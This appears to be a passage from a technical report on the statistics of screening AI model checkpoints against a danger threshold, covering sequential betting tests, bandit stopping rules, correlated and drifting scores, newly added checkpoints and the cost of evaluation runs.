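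Ordinary Thompson sampling, a popular bandit rule, breaks that condition. It draws a plausible true average for each arm, given the data so far, and runs the arm with the best draw. As evidence builds up, it keeps running the strongest arm even when the others still need testing. Kaufmann and colleagues found that it performed very badly on a list of five arms where none crossed the threshold. A simple rule that always runs the arm whose confidence bound is furthest towards the crossing side did as well as their own more elaborate method.

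### Published bounds and the cost of a clearance

If order doesn't affect the total, the main way to reduce the total needed for a clearance is to use tighter bounds. The table below applies several stopping bounds to case A with δ = 0.05. The figures for the three published bounds assume that the observed averages match the true ones, while the betting figures are approximate averages.

| Stopping bound | Runs for the checkpoint at 0.4 | Runs for each checkpoint at 0.1 | Total |
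|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | 132 | 7 | 268 |
| Betting with four accounts | 200 | 12 | 430 |
| Jourdan and Réda | 635 | 40 | 1,400 |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | 890 | 45 | 1,750 |
| HDoC | 1,070 | 48 | 1,980 |

The published bounds require three to five times as many runs as the simple betting test. HDoC and the bound from Jourdan and Réda divide δ by K even for clearing, and both assume every score is as noisy as a pass/fail score can be. Kaufmann and colleagues use the full δ for clearing, but their constant is about 11.8, compared with 3.0 for the simple betting test. Their formula covers many types of score, and its advantage appears only when δ is extremely small. They observed no errors in their main experiments and concluded that the thresholds were still conservative.

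The wider bounds in the published methods only delay the answer and don't make the methods less safe. But a developer who takes a stopping formula from a paper could end a 1,000-run screen undecided in case A, when a better bound would have cleared the list in fewer than 500 runs.

### Six fixed-confidence methods

Bandit researchers have mostly tried to find a crossing in fewer runs while keeping the number of runs needed to answer "none" close to the minimum. In the table below, H₁ is again the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over all checkpoints, and Δ is the gap of the strongest checkpoint. The last two columns give the main term of the proved bounds on the number of runs, without constants.

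| Method | How it chooses the next run | If none crosses | If some checkpoint crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDoC | Highest observed average plus a bonus for having few runs | H₁ ln(1/δ) for small δ | ln(1/δ)/Δ² for small δ |
| Murphy Sampling | Thompson sampling that assumes a crossing exists | Approaches the minimum, with no bound on the average | Approaches the minimum, with no bound on the average |
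| Sticky Track-and-Stop | Picks one possible answer and samples in the best proportions for proving it | Matches the minimum as δ shrinks | Matches the minimum as δ shrinks |
| APGAI with the Box rule | Highest index | Matches the minimum as δ shrinks, for normal scores | ln(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δᵢ² over crossing checkpoints |
| SEE | Alternates a loose search with a strict test of one candidate | H₁(ln(1/δ) + ln H₁) | ln(1/δ)/Δ² plus a search cost that does not depend on δ |
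| PSEEB | Runs several searches in turn | H₁ ln(H₁/δ) × ln K | Close to the minimum for any number of crossings |

The entries for "none" are similar because each is a sum over all the checkpoints. The entries in the other column vary more, and their guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

HDoC's bonus does not depend on δ, so it concentrates on the leading arm more than a rule based on strict upper bounds would. This helps it confirm a good arm quickly. But Li and Cheung point out that the bound proved for HDoC becomes infinite if any arm's average is exactly at the threshold, even when another arm is clearly above it.

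Murphy Sampling, named after Murphy's law, draws plausible true averages for the arms from its current posterior distribution. It discards draws until it gets one in which at least one arm crosses the threshold, then runs the best arm in that draw. If an arm does cross, the method soon behaves like ordinary Thompson sampling. If none does, the surviving draws are those in which one doubtful arm barely crosses, so the method keeps testing whichever arm it has not yet ruled out. As evidence grows that no arm crosses, it has to discard almost every draw, which makes it slow. On one list in which no arm crosses, Jourdan and Réda found that Murphy Sampling took about 100 seconds of computing time, while the other methods took about 10 milliseconds.

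Sticky Track-and-Stop, which Rémy Degenne and Wouter Koolen introduced in 2019, needs a fixed ordering of the possible answers and works on the first one that the data have not ruled out, so it does well if the right answer comes early. In a test by Jourdan and Réda, it took an average of 183 runs when the ordering put the strongest arms first and 20,574 when it put them last. A developer screening checkpoints would have no reliable way to choose the ordering. According to Li and Cheung, the best known bound for realistic values of δ also includes a term proportional to K²/Δ⁴.

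SEE (Sequential-Exploration-Exploitation), which Li and Cheung published in 2025, uses separate stages to find a checkpoint that may exceed the danger threshold and to confirm that it does. Each phase starts with an exploration stage that looks for a candidate under a loose error tolerance, which is 1/3 in the first phase and becomes three times stricter in each later one. If it finds a candidate, an exploitation stage tests it at error level δ, using separate runs so that lucky scores from the search do not count. If exploration returns "none", SEE accepts that answer only once the tolerance is below δ/3. With δ = 0.05, this cannot happen before the fourth phase. Only the final candidate needs evidence at level δ, so a stricter δ does not add runs to the search for it.

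SEE's guarantee is close to the best possible when exactly one arm crosses the threshold. PSEEB, which Li and Cheung introduced in 2026, extends this to any number of crossings by running several copies of the search in parallel. When many arms cross, PSEEB doesn't have to find the highest one, because another may take fewer samples to find and confirm. However, its bound on the samples needed to answer "none" has an extra factor of ln K, which is about 3 for 20 checkpoints. This is only an upper bound, but a developer who expects no checkpoint to cross has little reason to accept the extra factor.

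### What the stopping-time experiments measured

Jourdan and Réda compared stopping times on lists of 100 normally distributed arms, with δ = 0.01 and a threshold of 0. Some arms had a mean of 0.5 and the rest −0.5, and they ran each test 1,000 times. APGAI's stopping time stayed the same as the number of good arms increased, and was comparable to that of Track-and-Stop, which estimates the best sampling proportions from the data and samples to match them. Murphy Sampling, HDoC and the highest-upper-bound rule took longer, and their times rose with the number of good arms because they kept exploring good arms even though confirming one would have been enough.

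The number of good arms ranged from 5 to 95, so the experiment measured only how quickly each method raises a correct alarm. Two smaller lists without good arms are more relevant to a clearance. APGAI stopped after an average of 288 runs on one and 3,014 on the other. The other adaptive methods took about as long, and uniform sampling did poorly. This result is expected from the separate-tests argument when methods share a stopping rule.

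Li and Cheung ran APGAI on lists where every arm had an average of 0.25 and the threshold was 0.5, with δ = 0.001. It took an average of 5,099 runs for ten arms and 28,501 for fifty, or about 510 and 570 per arm. Applying Jourdan and Réda's stopping formula to a single arm gives about 520 and 580 runs. So although APGAI chose each run adaptively, it needed almost exactly as many runs as separate tests would.

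APGAI was much less reliable when there was a crossing. On lists with one arm 0.15 above the threshold and all others exactly at it, 37% of tests with ten arms and 55% of tests with fifty had not stopped after 50,000 runs per arm. The cause is the unlucky start described in the previous section. Here the wait can be endless because the index of an arm exactly at the threshold may never fall far enough. These lists are extreme, and Jourdan and Réda's theory excludes them, but arms just below the threshold would cause long delays for the same reason.

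The Box rule keeps this failure from becoming a missed crossing because it leaves the test undecided, whereas a fixed-budget version of APGAI might well have returned "none". On the stem-cell data, forced exploration reduced APGAI's average stopping time from 3,721 runs to 921. On the two lists without good arms, it changed the average by less than 1%.

### A faster test that can only raise an alarm

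Under the Box rule, an alarm needs a wealth of 400 on a single checkpoint. Sandoval and colleagues avoid this higher target by keeping one wealth shared across all checkpoints. Before each run, the developer chooses a checkpoint and places a bet, this time that it will pass. The result multiplies the shared wealth, and the next bet can be on any other checkpoint.

The developer tests the hypothesis that no checkpoint is above the threshold, which statisticians call a *global null*. If it is true, every available bet is fair or unfavourable, so no way of moving between checkpoints can make the game profitable. Ville's inequality then applies to the pot as a whole, and the developer can reject the global null at the 5% level when the pot reaches 20. Because there is only one game, the developer doesn't divide the 5% by K, and the required evidence falls from ln 400 = 6.0 units to ln 20 = 3.0.

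The remaining problem is choosing which arm to bet on. Sandoval and colleagues' algorithm, SPRUCE, estimates how fast the pot would grow on each arm and favours arms whose growth rate could plausibly be the highest. They prove that the pot eventually grows as fast as if the bettor had known the best arm from the start. As the permitted error rate approaches zero, the average time to an alarm also matches the lower bound, including the constant. For case C, a bettor who already knew about the checkpoint at 0.7 would need about 36 runs. At an error rate of 5%, SPRUCE would need more, because the runs used for searching are still a large part of the total.

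The alarm shows that at least one checkpoint crosses the danger threshold, but it does not identify which one with the same guarantee, because the pot may have grown through bets on several checkpoints. A developer could lock down the whole list at once and then use the Box rule to find which ones cross.

The test cannot show that no checkpoint on a list crosses the threshold. The pot tends to shrink or stay small if none crosses, but it may also stay small if one does and the bettor has yet to find it. Reversing the bets doesn't help. Suppose the developer used one shared pot to bet on failures and treated a wealth of 20 as evidence that no checkpoint crosses. If one of twenty checkpoints were dangerous, the developer could bet only on the nineteen harmless ones and reach a wealth of 20 without ever testing the dangerous one.

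Evidence for "none" must be evidence against each checkpoint crossing, and the smallest of the twenty separate clearing accounts provides it. If checkpoint j crosses, the smallest account never exceeds j's own account, which comes from a game that does not favour the developer. The developer doesn't know which checkpoint is j, but the definition of an e-process allows the game that bounds the account to differ for each possible j. The smallest account is therefore a valid e-process against "at least one checkpoint crosses". If betting on each checkpoint stops once its account reaches 20, the smallest account reaches 20 exactly when the last checkpoint clears, which is the Box rule's condition for answering "none".

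## Repeated tasks, drifting scores and a growing set of checkpoints

The guarantee behind the Box rule assumes that every new score is an independent draw with the same true average. Real test campaigns rarely meet that assumption, because developers reuse tasks, improve their tools halfway through and save new checkpoints after a screen has ended. Only some of these practices invalidate a clearance, since each guarantee depends on just part of the assumption.

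### What each guarantee assumes

A betting account does not require runs to be fully independent. If checkpoint j crosses the threshold, the game never favours the developer as long as the expected score of j's next run, given the results so far, is at least θ. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) states a similar condition for tests that cover several kinds of task. Past results may influence which kind comes next, but once the kind is chosen, the expected score must equal the fixed average for that kind.

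| Guarantee | What it assumes about the scores |
|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound, preset number of runs | Independent runs with the same success rate |
| Hoeffding bound, preset number of runs | Independent runs; if their rates differ, the bound covers the average rate |
| Clearance under the Box rule | If a checkpoint crosses, its next run averages at least θ, given its own past results |
| Alarm from one pot shared by all checkpoints | If none crosses, the next run averages at most θ, given every checkpoint's past results |
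| Error rates of APT, APGAI and similar methods | Independent runs with a constant average for each checkpoint |

The earlier intersection-union argument does not require checkpoints to be independent, so giving all twenty the same tasks does not by itself invalidate a clearance. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise prove an error guarantee for model rankings that holds under any dependence between the comparisons.

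Shared tasks restrict how the developer may bet. If every checkpoint works through the same random list and nineteen have already failed task 7, the task is probably hard, so betting heavily that the twentieth will fail it is profitable even if that checkpoint crosses the danger threshold. The clearance stays valid if the developer bets on each checkpoint using only that checkpoint's own results, or fixes the bets in advance, as with the four accounts described earlier. The developer can also bet first and then draw a new task at random.

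Repeated tasks affect the shared pot more because it combines results from several checkpoints. If one harmless checkpoint has just passed task 7, a bet that another will pass the same task may favour the developer, which can push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

### How much repeated runs are worth

Suppose a test has 50 tasks and the developer runs each 10 times. Some tasks are easier than others for a given checkpoint, so the ten results for one task tend to agree. The *within-task correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks have the same success rate and 1 if every task gives the same result each time.

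With m runs per task, the variance of the overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the *effective sample size*. For ρ = 0.5, that is

500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 91.

Further repeats add almost nothing. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 100 here.

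Ignoring the correlation makes a missed crossing more likely. With 500 independent runs, the exact binomial bound clears a checkpoint with up to 231 passes, and a checkpoint with a true rate of 0.5 scores that low at most 5% of the time. If the 500 runs instead come from 50 randomly chosen tasks with ρ = 0.5, that checkpoint scores that low roughly a quarter of the time.

Clustering is a bigger problem at low thresholds. Kaur notes that it always raises the chance of seeing no harmful outputs. At a threshold of 1%, about 300 clean runs are enough to clear a checkpoint if the runs are independent. But if they consist of 30 tasks repeated 10 times each, with ρ = 0.5, a checkpoint exactly at the threshold would produce 300 clean runs about 41% of the time. This figure assumes a *beta-binomial* model, a standard way to let success rates vary between tasks.

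A correlation of 0.5 is ordinary for AI agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. They usually ran each question 64 times.

Stronger agents can be more consistent still. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two four times and six never. Those counts imply a correlation of about 0.93 between runs of the same task, so the 250 runs provide about as much information as 53 independent runs.

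Different tasks can also be near-copies of one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, generates an average of about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation among questions from the same rule is about 0.9, which reduces the benchmark's effective size to between 127 and 133 questions.

Having a model grade the same answer repeatedly also doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

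### These 50 tasks or tasks of this kind

A developer might claim that a checkpoint averages below θ on these 50 tasks, or that it does so on the wider class of tasks they represent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the average as an estimate for the wider class is

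(τ² + σ²/m) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and σ² is the average variance of a single run within a task. More repeats shrink only σ²/m. For a claim about the 50 tasks themselves, τ² drops out, so enough repeats can make the estimate as precise as the developer wants.

*Contain, Conform, Compare* (2026) shows how steady scores on a fixed set of tasks can be. A small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions, and succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in the first session and 97 of 512 in the second. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. The standard deviation between sessions was about 1.0 percentage point, whereas the usual formula for independent runs gives 1.75. That formula therefore overstates the uncertainty about these particular tasks, although it understates the uncertainty about the wider class of tasks.

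A danger assessment can depend on whether its claim covers only the tasks tested or also similar tasks. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted 20 Windows tasks five times each and solved an average of 24%. The 95% interval was 17.2% to 30.8% when it reflected only the variation between runs, and 9.0% to 41.0% when it allowed for the choice of tasks. If the danger threshold were 35%, only the narrower interval would support clearing the model.

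A danger threshold usually concerns a wider class of tasks than those in a benchmark, because attackers do not limit themselves to the benchmark. Milletarì and Kundu treat the benchmark's tasks as random draws from that class in their formula, and they warn that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

### Testing the wider class

The simplest way to support the wider claim is to draw a new task at random for every run. Each run's expected score is then the class average, regardless of earlier results, so the sequential test works unchanged. Mustahsan and colleagues show that this also makes the best use of a fixed number of runs, since variance is lowest with as many tasks and as few repeats as possible. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs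 each.

A developer with only 50 tasks can draw from them at random, with repeats allowed, and make a valid claim about those 50. Running them in a fixed order is risky. Suppose a checkpoint always passes 26 tasks and always fails the other 24, so its average of 0.52 crosses the threshold. If the 24 failed tasks come first, a developer who bets half its wealth on each failure will exceed the target of 20 after eight runs and wrongly clear the checkpoint.

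In simulations with ten models and 100 test items, Gao and colleagues found that a method designed for a stream of identical, independent items produced too many false claims when the items differed or depended on one another.

If the developer has already run each task ten times, it can treat each task as one *block* and use the average of the ten runs as a single score. The betting test works with any score between 0 and 1, and correlation within a block no longer matters. But this reduces 500 runs to 50 observations, so Hoeffding's bound clears a checkpoint only if its average is below about 0.33, compared with 0.44 for 500 independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, a checkpoint with a true average of 0.4 would score that low only about 8% of the time.

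Larger blocks protect against more kinds of dependence. Gao and colleagues point out that different random seeds do not make runs independent if the runs share a cache, a provider's internal state or a source of randomness in the grader. For a fixed benchmark, they fall back on counting a complete pass as one observation, which can take many more runs. If every pass averages 0.3, clearing a checkpoint at θ = 0.5 takes nine passes even with the largest possible bets. With 50 tasks, that is 450 runs, compared with about 36 random single draws with the best bet. On one benchmark, Gao and colleagues' method identified the top four of ten models after four passes when it used smaller blocks, but could not do so within 20 passes when each pass was one block.

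Kaur applies the same principle to human testers. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has completed only one trial. An independent repeat requires starting again with a different operator or seed.

The developer may also want to divide the class into parts, or *strata*, such as planning an attack and troubleshooting it. Hait compares one guarantee for the overall average with a separate guarantee for each of J equal parts. Separate guarantees make the overall interval at least √J times as wide and require on the order of J times as many runs. With four parts, the interval is at least twice as wide and testing takes roughly four times as long. A developer who needs only the overall average should draw tasks from the parts in their intended proportions and pool the results. Separate guarantees are worth the extra runs if a high score on one part alone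 would be dangerous.

Statistical corrections after the fact are less reliable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen an interval when related questions have similar scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that such intervals fail in small evaluations and that, among the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage across sample sizes. That model depends on an assumption about how success rates vary between clusters, so its bound is not guaranteed to hold for all true rates. Kaur also warns against entering an effective sample size, such as 91, into the exact binomial formula, which applies only to a whole number of independent trials.

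### When the test changes during the campaign

Although a saved checkpoint stays fixed during testing, engineers may change the test by repairing a tool, rewriting a prompt, replacing a grader or finding better elicitation. In the kernel-exploit evaluation, for example, the five extra Windows runs used a revised prompt with more instructions on recovering from crashes and submitting answers. As the title of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) suggests, an agent's score reflects the whole setup, not just the model. Better tools and elicitation tend to raise scores, so early results may understate the danger.

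Suppose a checkpoint has a success rate of 0.3 for its first 120 runs. A better tool then raises the rate to 0.6, and the developer does 40 more runs. If the results match those rates, the checkpoint passes 36 + 24 = 60 of 160 runs, an average of 0.375. Its 95% upper bound is

0.375 + √( ln 20 / 320 ) ≈ 0.47.

The bound is below the threshold of 0.5, so the developer clears a checkpoint that now crosses it.

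The calculation is correct, but the bound covers only the average of the success rates in force during the 160 runs, which was 0.375. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) proves that certain time-uniform bounds cover this *running average*, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives an approximate version for large samples. The running average also depends on the developer's schedule. With 40 runs before the change and 120 after, it would have been 0.525.

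A betting account has the same weakness. When it reaches 20, the developer can reject the hypothesis that the checkpoint's rate was at or above θ throughout, but not the possibility that the rate has since risen above θ. In this example, the four-account test would probably have cleared the checkpoint after about 50 runs, and the developer would never have tried the better tool on it.

### Restarts, windows and change detection

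The safest policy is to freeze the prompts, tools, graders and elicitation before the first run that counts. Gao and colleagues assume such a fixed protocol in their guarantees. The drawback is that any improvement found during the campaign can't be used until the next one.

If the test changes, the developer can *restart* by discarding the earlier scores and resetting each account to 1. In the example, this removes 120 runs. The remaining 40 give a lower bound of 0.41 and an upper bound of 0.79, so the checkpoint becomes undecided, which is the right result until the developer has more data.

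Restarts must not depend on the scores. A developer who restarted whenever an account was doing badly would get a new 5% chance of a missed crossing each time. To allow for ten attempts, the developer could require a wealth of 200 instead of 20. For a checkpoint at 0.4, this raises the number of runs needed with the best bet from about 149 to about 263.

A *sliding window* uses only the most recent runs, so nobody has to decide when to restart, but its precision stops improving once the window is full. With a window of 100 runs, Hoeffding's bound clears a checkpoint only if its recent average is below about 0.38, so a checkpoint steady at 0.4 may go uncleared for a very long time, until its recent average falls low enough by chance. Checking the window repeatedly would require an even wider bound. The window also reacts late. In the example, its average would typically stay low enough for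 a clearance during the first 25 runs with the better tool.

*Change detection* keeps the old data unless the scores appear to have shifted. The difference between 36 passes in 120 runs and 24 in 40 is about 3.4 standard errors, which the developer would notice. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 also crosses the threshold, but with the same numbers of runs the difference would typically be only 1.1 standard errors. Not detecting a change is therefore weak evidence that the test stayed the same.

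Developers can look for drift more directly by rerunning an unchanged reference model. *Contain, Conform, Compare* does this in every session, alongside the new candidates. The two baseline results, 103 and 97, differ by 0.8 standard deviations, which is no sign of drift. But each check took 512 runs and could still easily miss a shift of less than about three percentage points. A weak reference model's score may also stay the same when a new tool is added that only stronger checkpoints can use.

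Sequential methods often keep the tightest bounds found so far, which is harmless only if the true average is constant. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) recommends against intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones when the average may drift. The Box rule has a similar problem if the developer permanently drops a checkpoint as soon as its upper bound falls below θ.

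### Why adaptive sampling makes drift worse

Under uniform sampling in rotation, every checkpoint gets about the same mixture of old and new test conditions. An adaptive rule runs different checkpoints at different times, so the mixture can differ between them. In case A, the nineteen checkpoints at 0.1 need only about 12 runs each to clear. If a better tool becomes available after that, the developer tries it only on the remaining checkpoint and never learns whether it would have raised the other nineteen above the threshold.

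Averaging old and new runs together can even reverse a comparison. Suppose checkpoint X succeeds 30% of the time with the old tool and 60% with the new one, while Y succeeds 20% and 50% of the time. X is stronger with both tools. If an adaptive rule gives X 120 old runs and 40 new ones, its average is 0.375. If it gives Y 20 old runs and 140 new ones, Y's average is about 0.46, and Y appears stronger. This reversal is known as *Simpson's paradox*, and Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023) warn in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits* that it can occur when adaptive experiments use ordinary averages.

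Their remedy is to choose each run at random with known probabilities, then divide the score by the probability p of having chosen that checkpoint. Every checkpoint that was not run counts as zero for that round. Averaged over the whole campaign, this *inverse-probability weighting* gives an unbiased estimate of what each checkpoint would have scored if the developer had run it every time. The variance grows as p shrinks, because a single pass by a checkpoint with p = 0.01 counts as 100. The estimate also describes the whole campaign rather than current behaviour. In the earlier example, if the tool changed three-quarters of the way through, the estimate would centre on 0.375, while the current rate is 0.6.

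### What the theory of drifting bandits guarantees

Theorists have studied drift mainly in the search for the best arm. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) let an opponent set every arm's score for every round before the test begins. The goal is to find the arm with the highest total over all rounds. They point out that an opponent can easily fool a method that samples in a predictable pattern or drops arms early.

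For this problem, choosing arms uniformly at random is close to the best possible strategy. With K arms, n runs and a difference of Δ between the two highest averages, they bound its error by

K × exp( −3nΔ² / (28K) ).

For 20 arms and a difference of 0.1, the bound falls to 5% after about 112,000 runs. No method can guarantee a faster rate, apart from constants, on lists of at least 4,096 arms. In the proof, the method rarely samples one of the arms in the first half of the test. In the second half, the opponent adjusts the scores so that this arm almost ties with the leader. The correct answer then depends on a small difference in the first half, which the method can no longer measure.

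Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show that no method can be optimal for both stable and drifting scores. Their compromise, P1, ranks the arms by estimated score and samples them with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 20 checkpoints, the top-ranked one would get about 28% of the runs and the lowest-ranked about 1.4%, so every checkpoint could still be run after a later improvement in the test. Xiong and colleagues extend this approach to arms that share known features.

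Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits*, find the best achievable error rate for such arms, up to constants in the exponent. Shared features can make the problem much easier, but for unrelated arms the difficulty remains on the order of K/Δ². They too look for the arm with the highest average over the whole test. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that predicting the best arm in the next round is impossible if scores can change arbitrarily.

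*Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (Zierahn, Koolen and colleagues, 2026) assumes a milder form of drift, in which every arm's average shifts by the same amount in a given round. A more lenient grader might have roughly this effect. Even so, an opponent who sets the shifts can hide all the differences between arms from any method that chooses arms predictably. The usual likelihood-ratio stopping rule also fails, because it makes too many errors if it ignores the shifts and never stops if it allows for them.

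Their solution combines random sampling with inverse-probability weights. In a test with four arms and a permitted error of 10%, it needed about 28,000 to 29,500 runs on average, compared with about 4,000 for a standard method without shifts. It finds the best arm but doesn't show whether that arm is above or below a fixed threshold θ, because a shift common to all arms can move all their scores across θ.

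A developer could adapt this method by replacing the numerical threshold with a reference model of known danger, included as an extra arm. If the method picks the reference as the best arm, every checkpoint is weaker than the reference, even if the scores drifted. Zierahn and colleagues' error guarantee requires only that the best arm stay the same throughout, so the differences between arms can change. The guarantee would not apply if a new tool moved a checkpoint above the reference partway through.

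None of these methods shows that every checkpoint is below θ on the current version of the test, which would require running every checkpoint on that version. The developer can use an adaptive search to improve the elicitation, then freeze the test and screen the whole list again. In case A, the final screen would take about 430 runs if the success rates had not changed.

### Checkpoints that arrive after a clearance

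Suppose the developer clears its 20 checkpoints and then saves five more. The earlier clearance still applies to the original list and the original version of the test, but it does not cover the new checkpoints, even if they were trained from cleared ones. Each new checkpoint needs its own account, starting at 1, and its own runs. An earlier checkpoint's low score may be why the developer kept training that branch, so the score cannot also count as evidence about the new checkpoints that came from it.

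The developer can extend the clearance to new checkpoints without using a smaller δ. Suppose it tests each checkpoint on arrival and then, if every account has reached 20, announces that no checkpoint so far crosses the threshold. Let j be the first checkpoint to arrive that does cross it. Every announcement before j arrives is correct, and every later one requires j's account to have reached 20. That account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer has at most a 5% chance of ever making a wrong announcement, however many checkpoints arrive.

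This argument requires every earlier checkpoint to remain on the list. It fails if the developer removes a checkpoint after an alarm and keeps testing the others, because the next crossing checkpoint has its own 5% chance of being wrongly cleared. It also fails if each announcement covers only the latest batch, because the risks add up. With a crossing checkpoint in each of twelve monthly batches, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 60%.

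For separate announcements, the developer has to divide δ among the rounds. If it knows there will be twelve rounds, it can give each one δ/12. If it doesn't know the number, it can give round r a share of δ/(r(r + 1)). These shares add up to at most δ even if the rounds never end. The table shows the effect for δ = 0.05, with run counts that assume the best bet against a checkpoint at 0.4.

| Round | Permitted error | Wealth needed to clear | Approximate runs |
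|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 183 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 238 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 600 | 318 |
| 12 | 0.032% | 3,120 | 400 |
| Any round, with twelve equal shares | 0.42% | 240 | 272 |

The open-ended plan is cheaper at first and more expensive later.

False alarms need a similar plan, since the alarm target of K/δ assumes the developer knows K in advance. The developer can instead give the i-th checkpoint to arrive a false-alarm share of δ/(i(i + 1)). The target for the 20th checkpoint then rises from 400 to 8,400, which takes about 50% more evidence. Gao and colleagues' ranking method also requires the user to fix the list of comparisons before the runs that count, so a model added later needs a new analysis.

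If the five new checkpoints each score 0.1, testing them at the original δ takes only about 60 runs. But new checkpoints often come with new elicitation, and if the developer has improved the test since the first clearance, it cannot combine the old and new results into a single claim about all 25 under the current test. To make that claim, it would also have to retest the original 20, which takes more runs than before if the improved test brings their scores closer to the threshold.

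## Cutting the cost of expensive evaluations

With the sequential test described earlier, clearing 20 checkpoints takes about 430 runs in case A and 4,000 in case B. Whether a developer can afford that depends on the price of a run, and published prices range from a few cents to thousands of dollars.

### What runs cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which work through tasks using tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. For 50 software-repair tasks on the same leaderboard, Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, reports a median cost of $3.26 per task, with a range from $0.08 to $32 depending on the model and the software that manages its tools and steps. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which uses 58,197 task records from the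 leaderboard, warns that inconsistent cost accounting can distort comparisons between agents, so a budget based on published prices needs some slack.

Longer tasks cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 75 attempts at MLE-Bench cost about $5,500. In each attempt, an agent has 24 hours to enter a machine-learning competition. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce a research paper. Each attempt by OpenAI's o1 cost about $400, and having a smaller model grade it cost another $66. Grading with o1 would cost about $830, twice as much as the attempt. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on a single research task.

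The table shows these prices multiplied by the run counts for a threshold of 0.5. The 100-run column is the minimum for 20 checkpoints that never pass.

| Kind of run | Price per run | 100 runs | Case A, 430 runs | Case B, 4,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, median | $3.26 | $330 | $1,400 | $13,000 |
| Software repair, most expensive | $32 | $3,200 | $14,000 | $128,000 |
| MLE-Bench | $73 | $7,300 | $31,000 | $290,000 |
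| PaperBench, graded by the smaller model | $466 | $47,000 | $200,000 | $1.9 million |
| METR's research task, at the spending limit | $10,000 | $1 million | $4.3 million | $40 million |

A developer testing its own model pays for computing time rather than the public price, so its bill may be lower. Human graders would raise the bill. At $150 an hour, the rate METR's comparison assumed for human researchers, one hour of expert grading per run would add about $65,000 in case A and $600,000 in case B.

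Human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps novices, are slower still. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in person for eight weeks. Those with AI help could switch between models from three companies, so the result can't be attributed to any one model, let alone one checkpoint. If each participant counted as a run, case A would need about 430 people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks instead of laboratory work, but still allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

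METR (2026) concludes that rigorous long-term trials do not fit commercial release schedules. It recommends running one every six months to check whether benchmarks predict real effects, and sees a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost. For screening, this means using a trial to justify a cheaper test and its threshold, then running that test on the checkpoints.

### Testing in two or three rounds

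A developer can run out of time before running out of money. The checkpoint at 0.4 in case A takes about 200 runs to clear. If each run took 24 hours and the developer did them one at a time, the test would take more than six months. Kapoor and colleagues' software runs agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts weeks of testing to hours.

In parallel testing, the developer usually launches many runs together in a round, or *batch*, and makes new decisions only when the results are in. This makes testing less adaptive, but a few rounds are enough to keep most of the savings in case A. Each of the first three plans below has about an 88% chance of clearing the list.

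| Rounds | Runs per checkpoint | Average total in case A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 30, then 370 more for each one not yet cleared | 1,000 |
| 3 | 15, then 25 more, then 360 more for each one not yet cleared | 740 |
| A decision after every run | As many as needed | 430 |

The one-round plan uses the exact binomial bound, while the two- and three-round plans use the four betting accounts described earlier. Most of the saving comes after the first round, when nearly all the weak checkpoints drop out. With 24-hour runs and enough machines, the three-round plan takes three days.

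Case B has no weak checkpoints, so a short first round would remove few checkpoints. A single round of about 430 runs per checkpoint, or 8,600 in total, has a similar chance of clearing the list. Deciding after every run would roughly halve that total.

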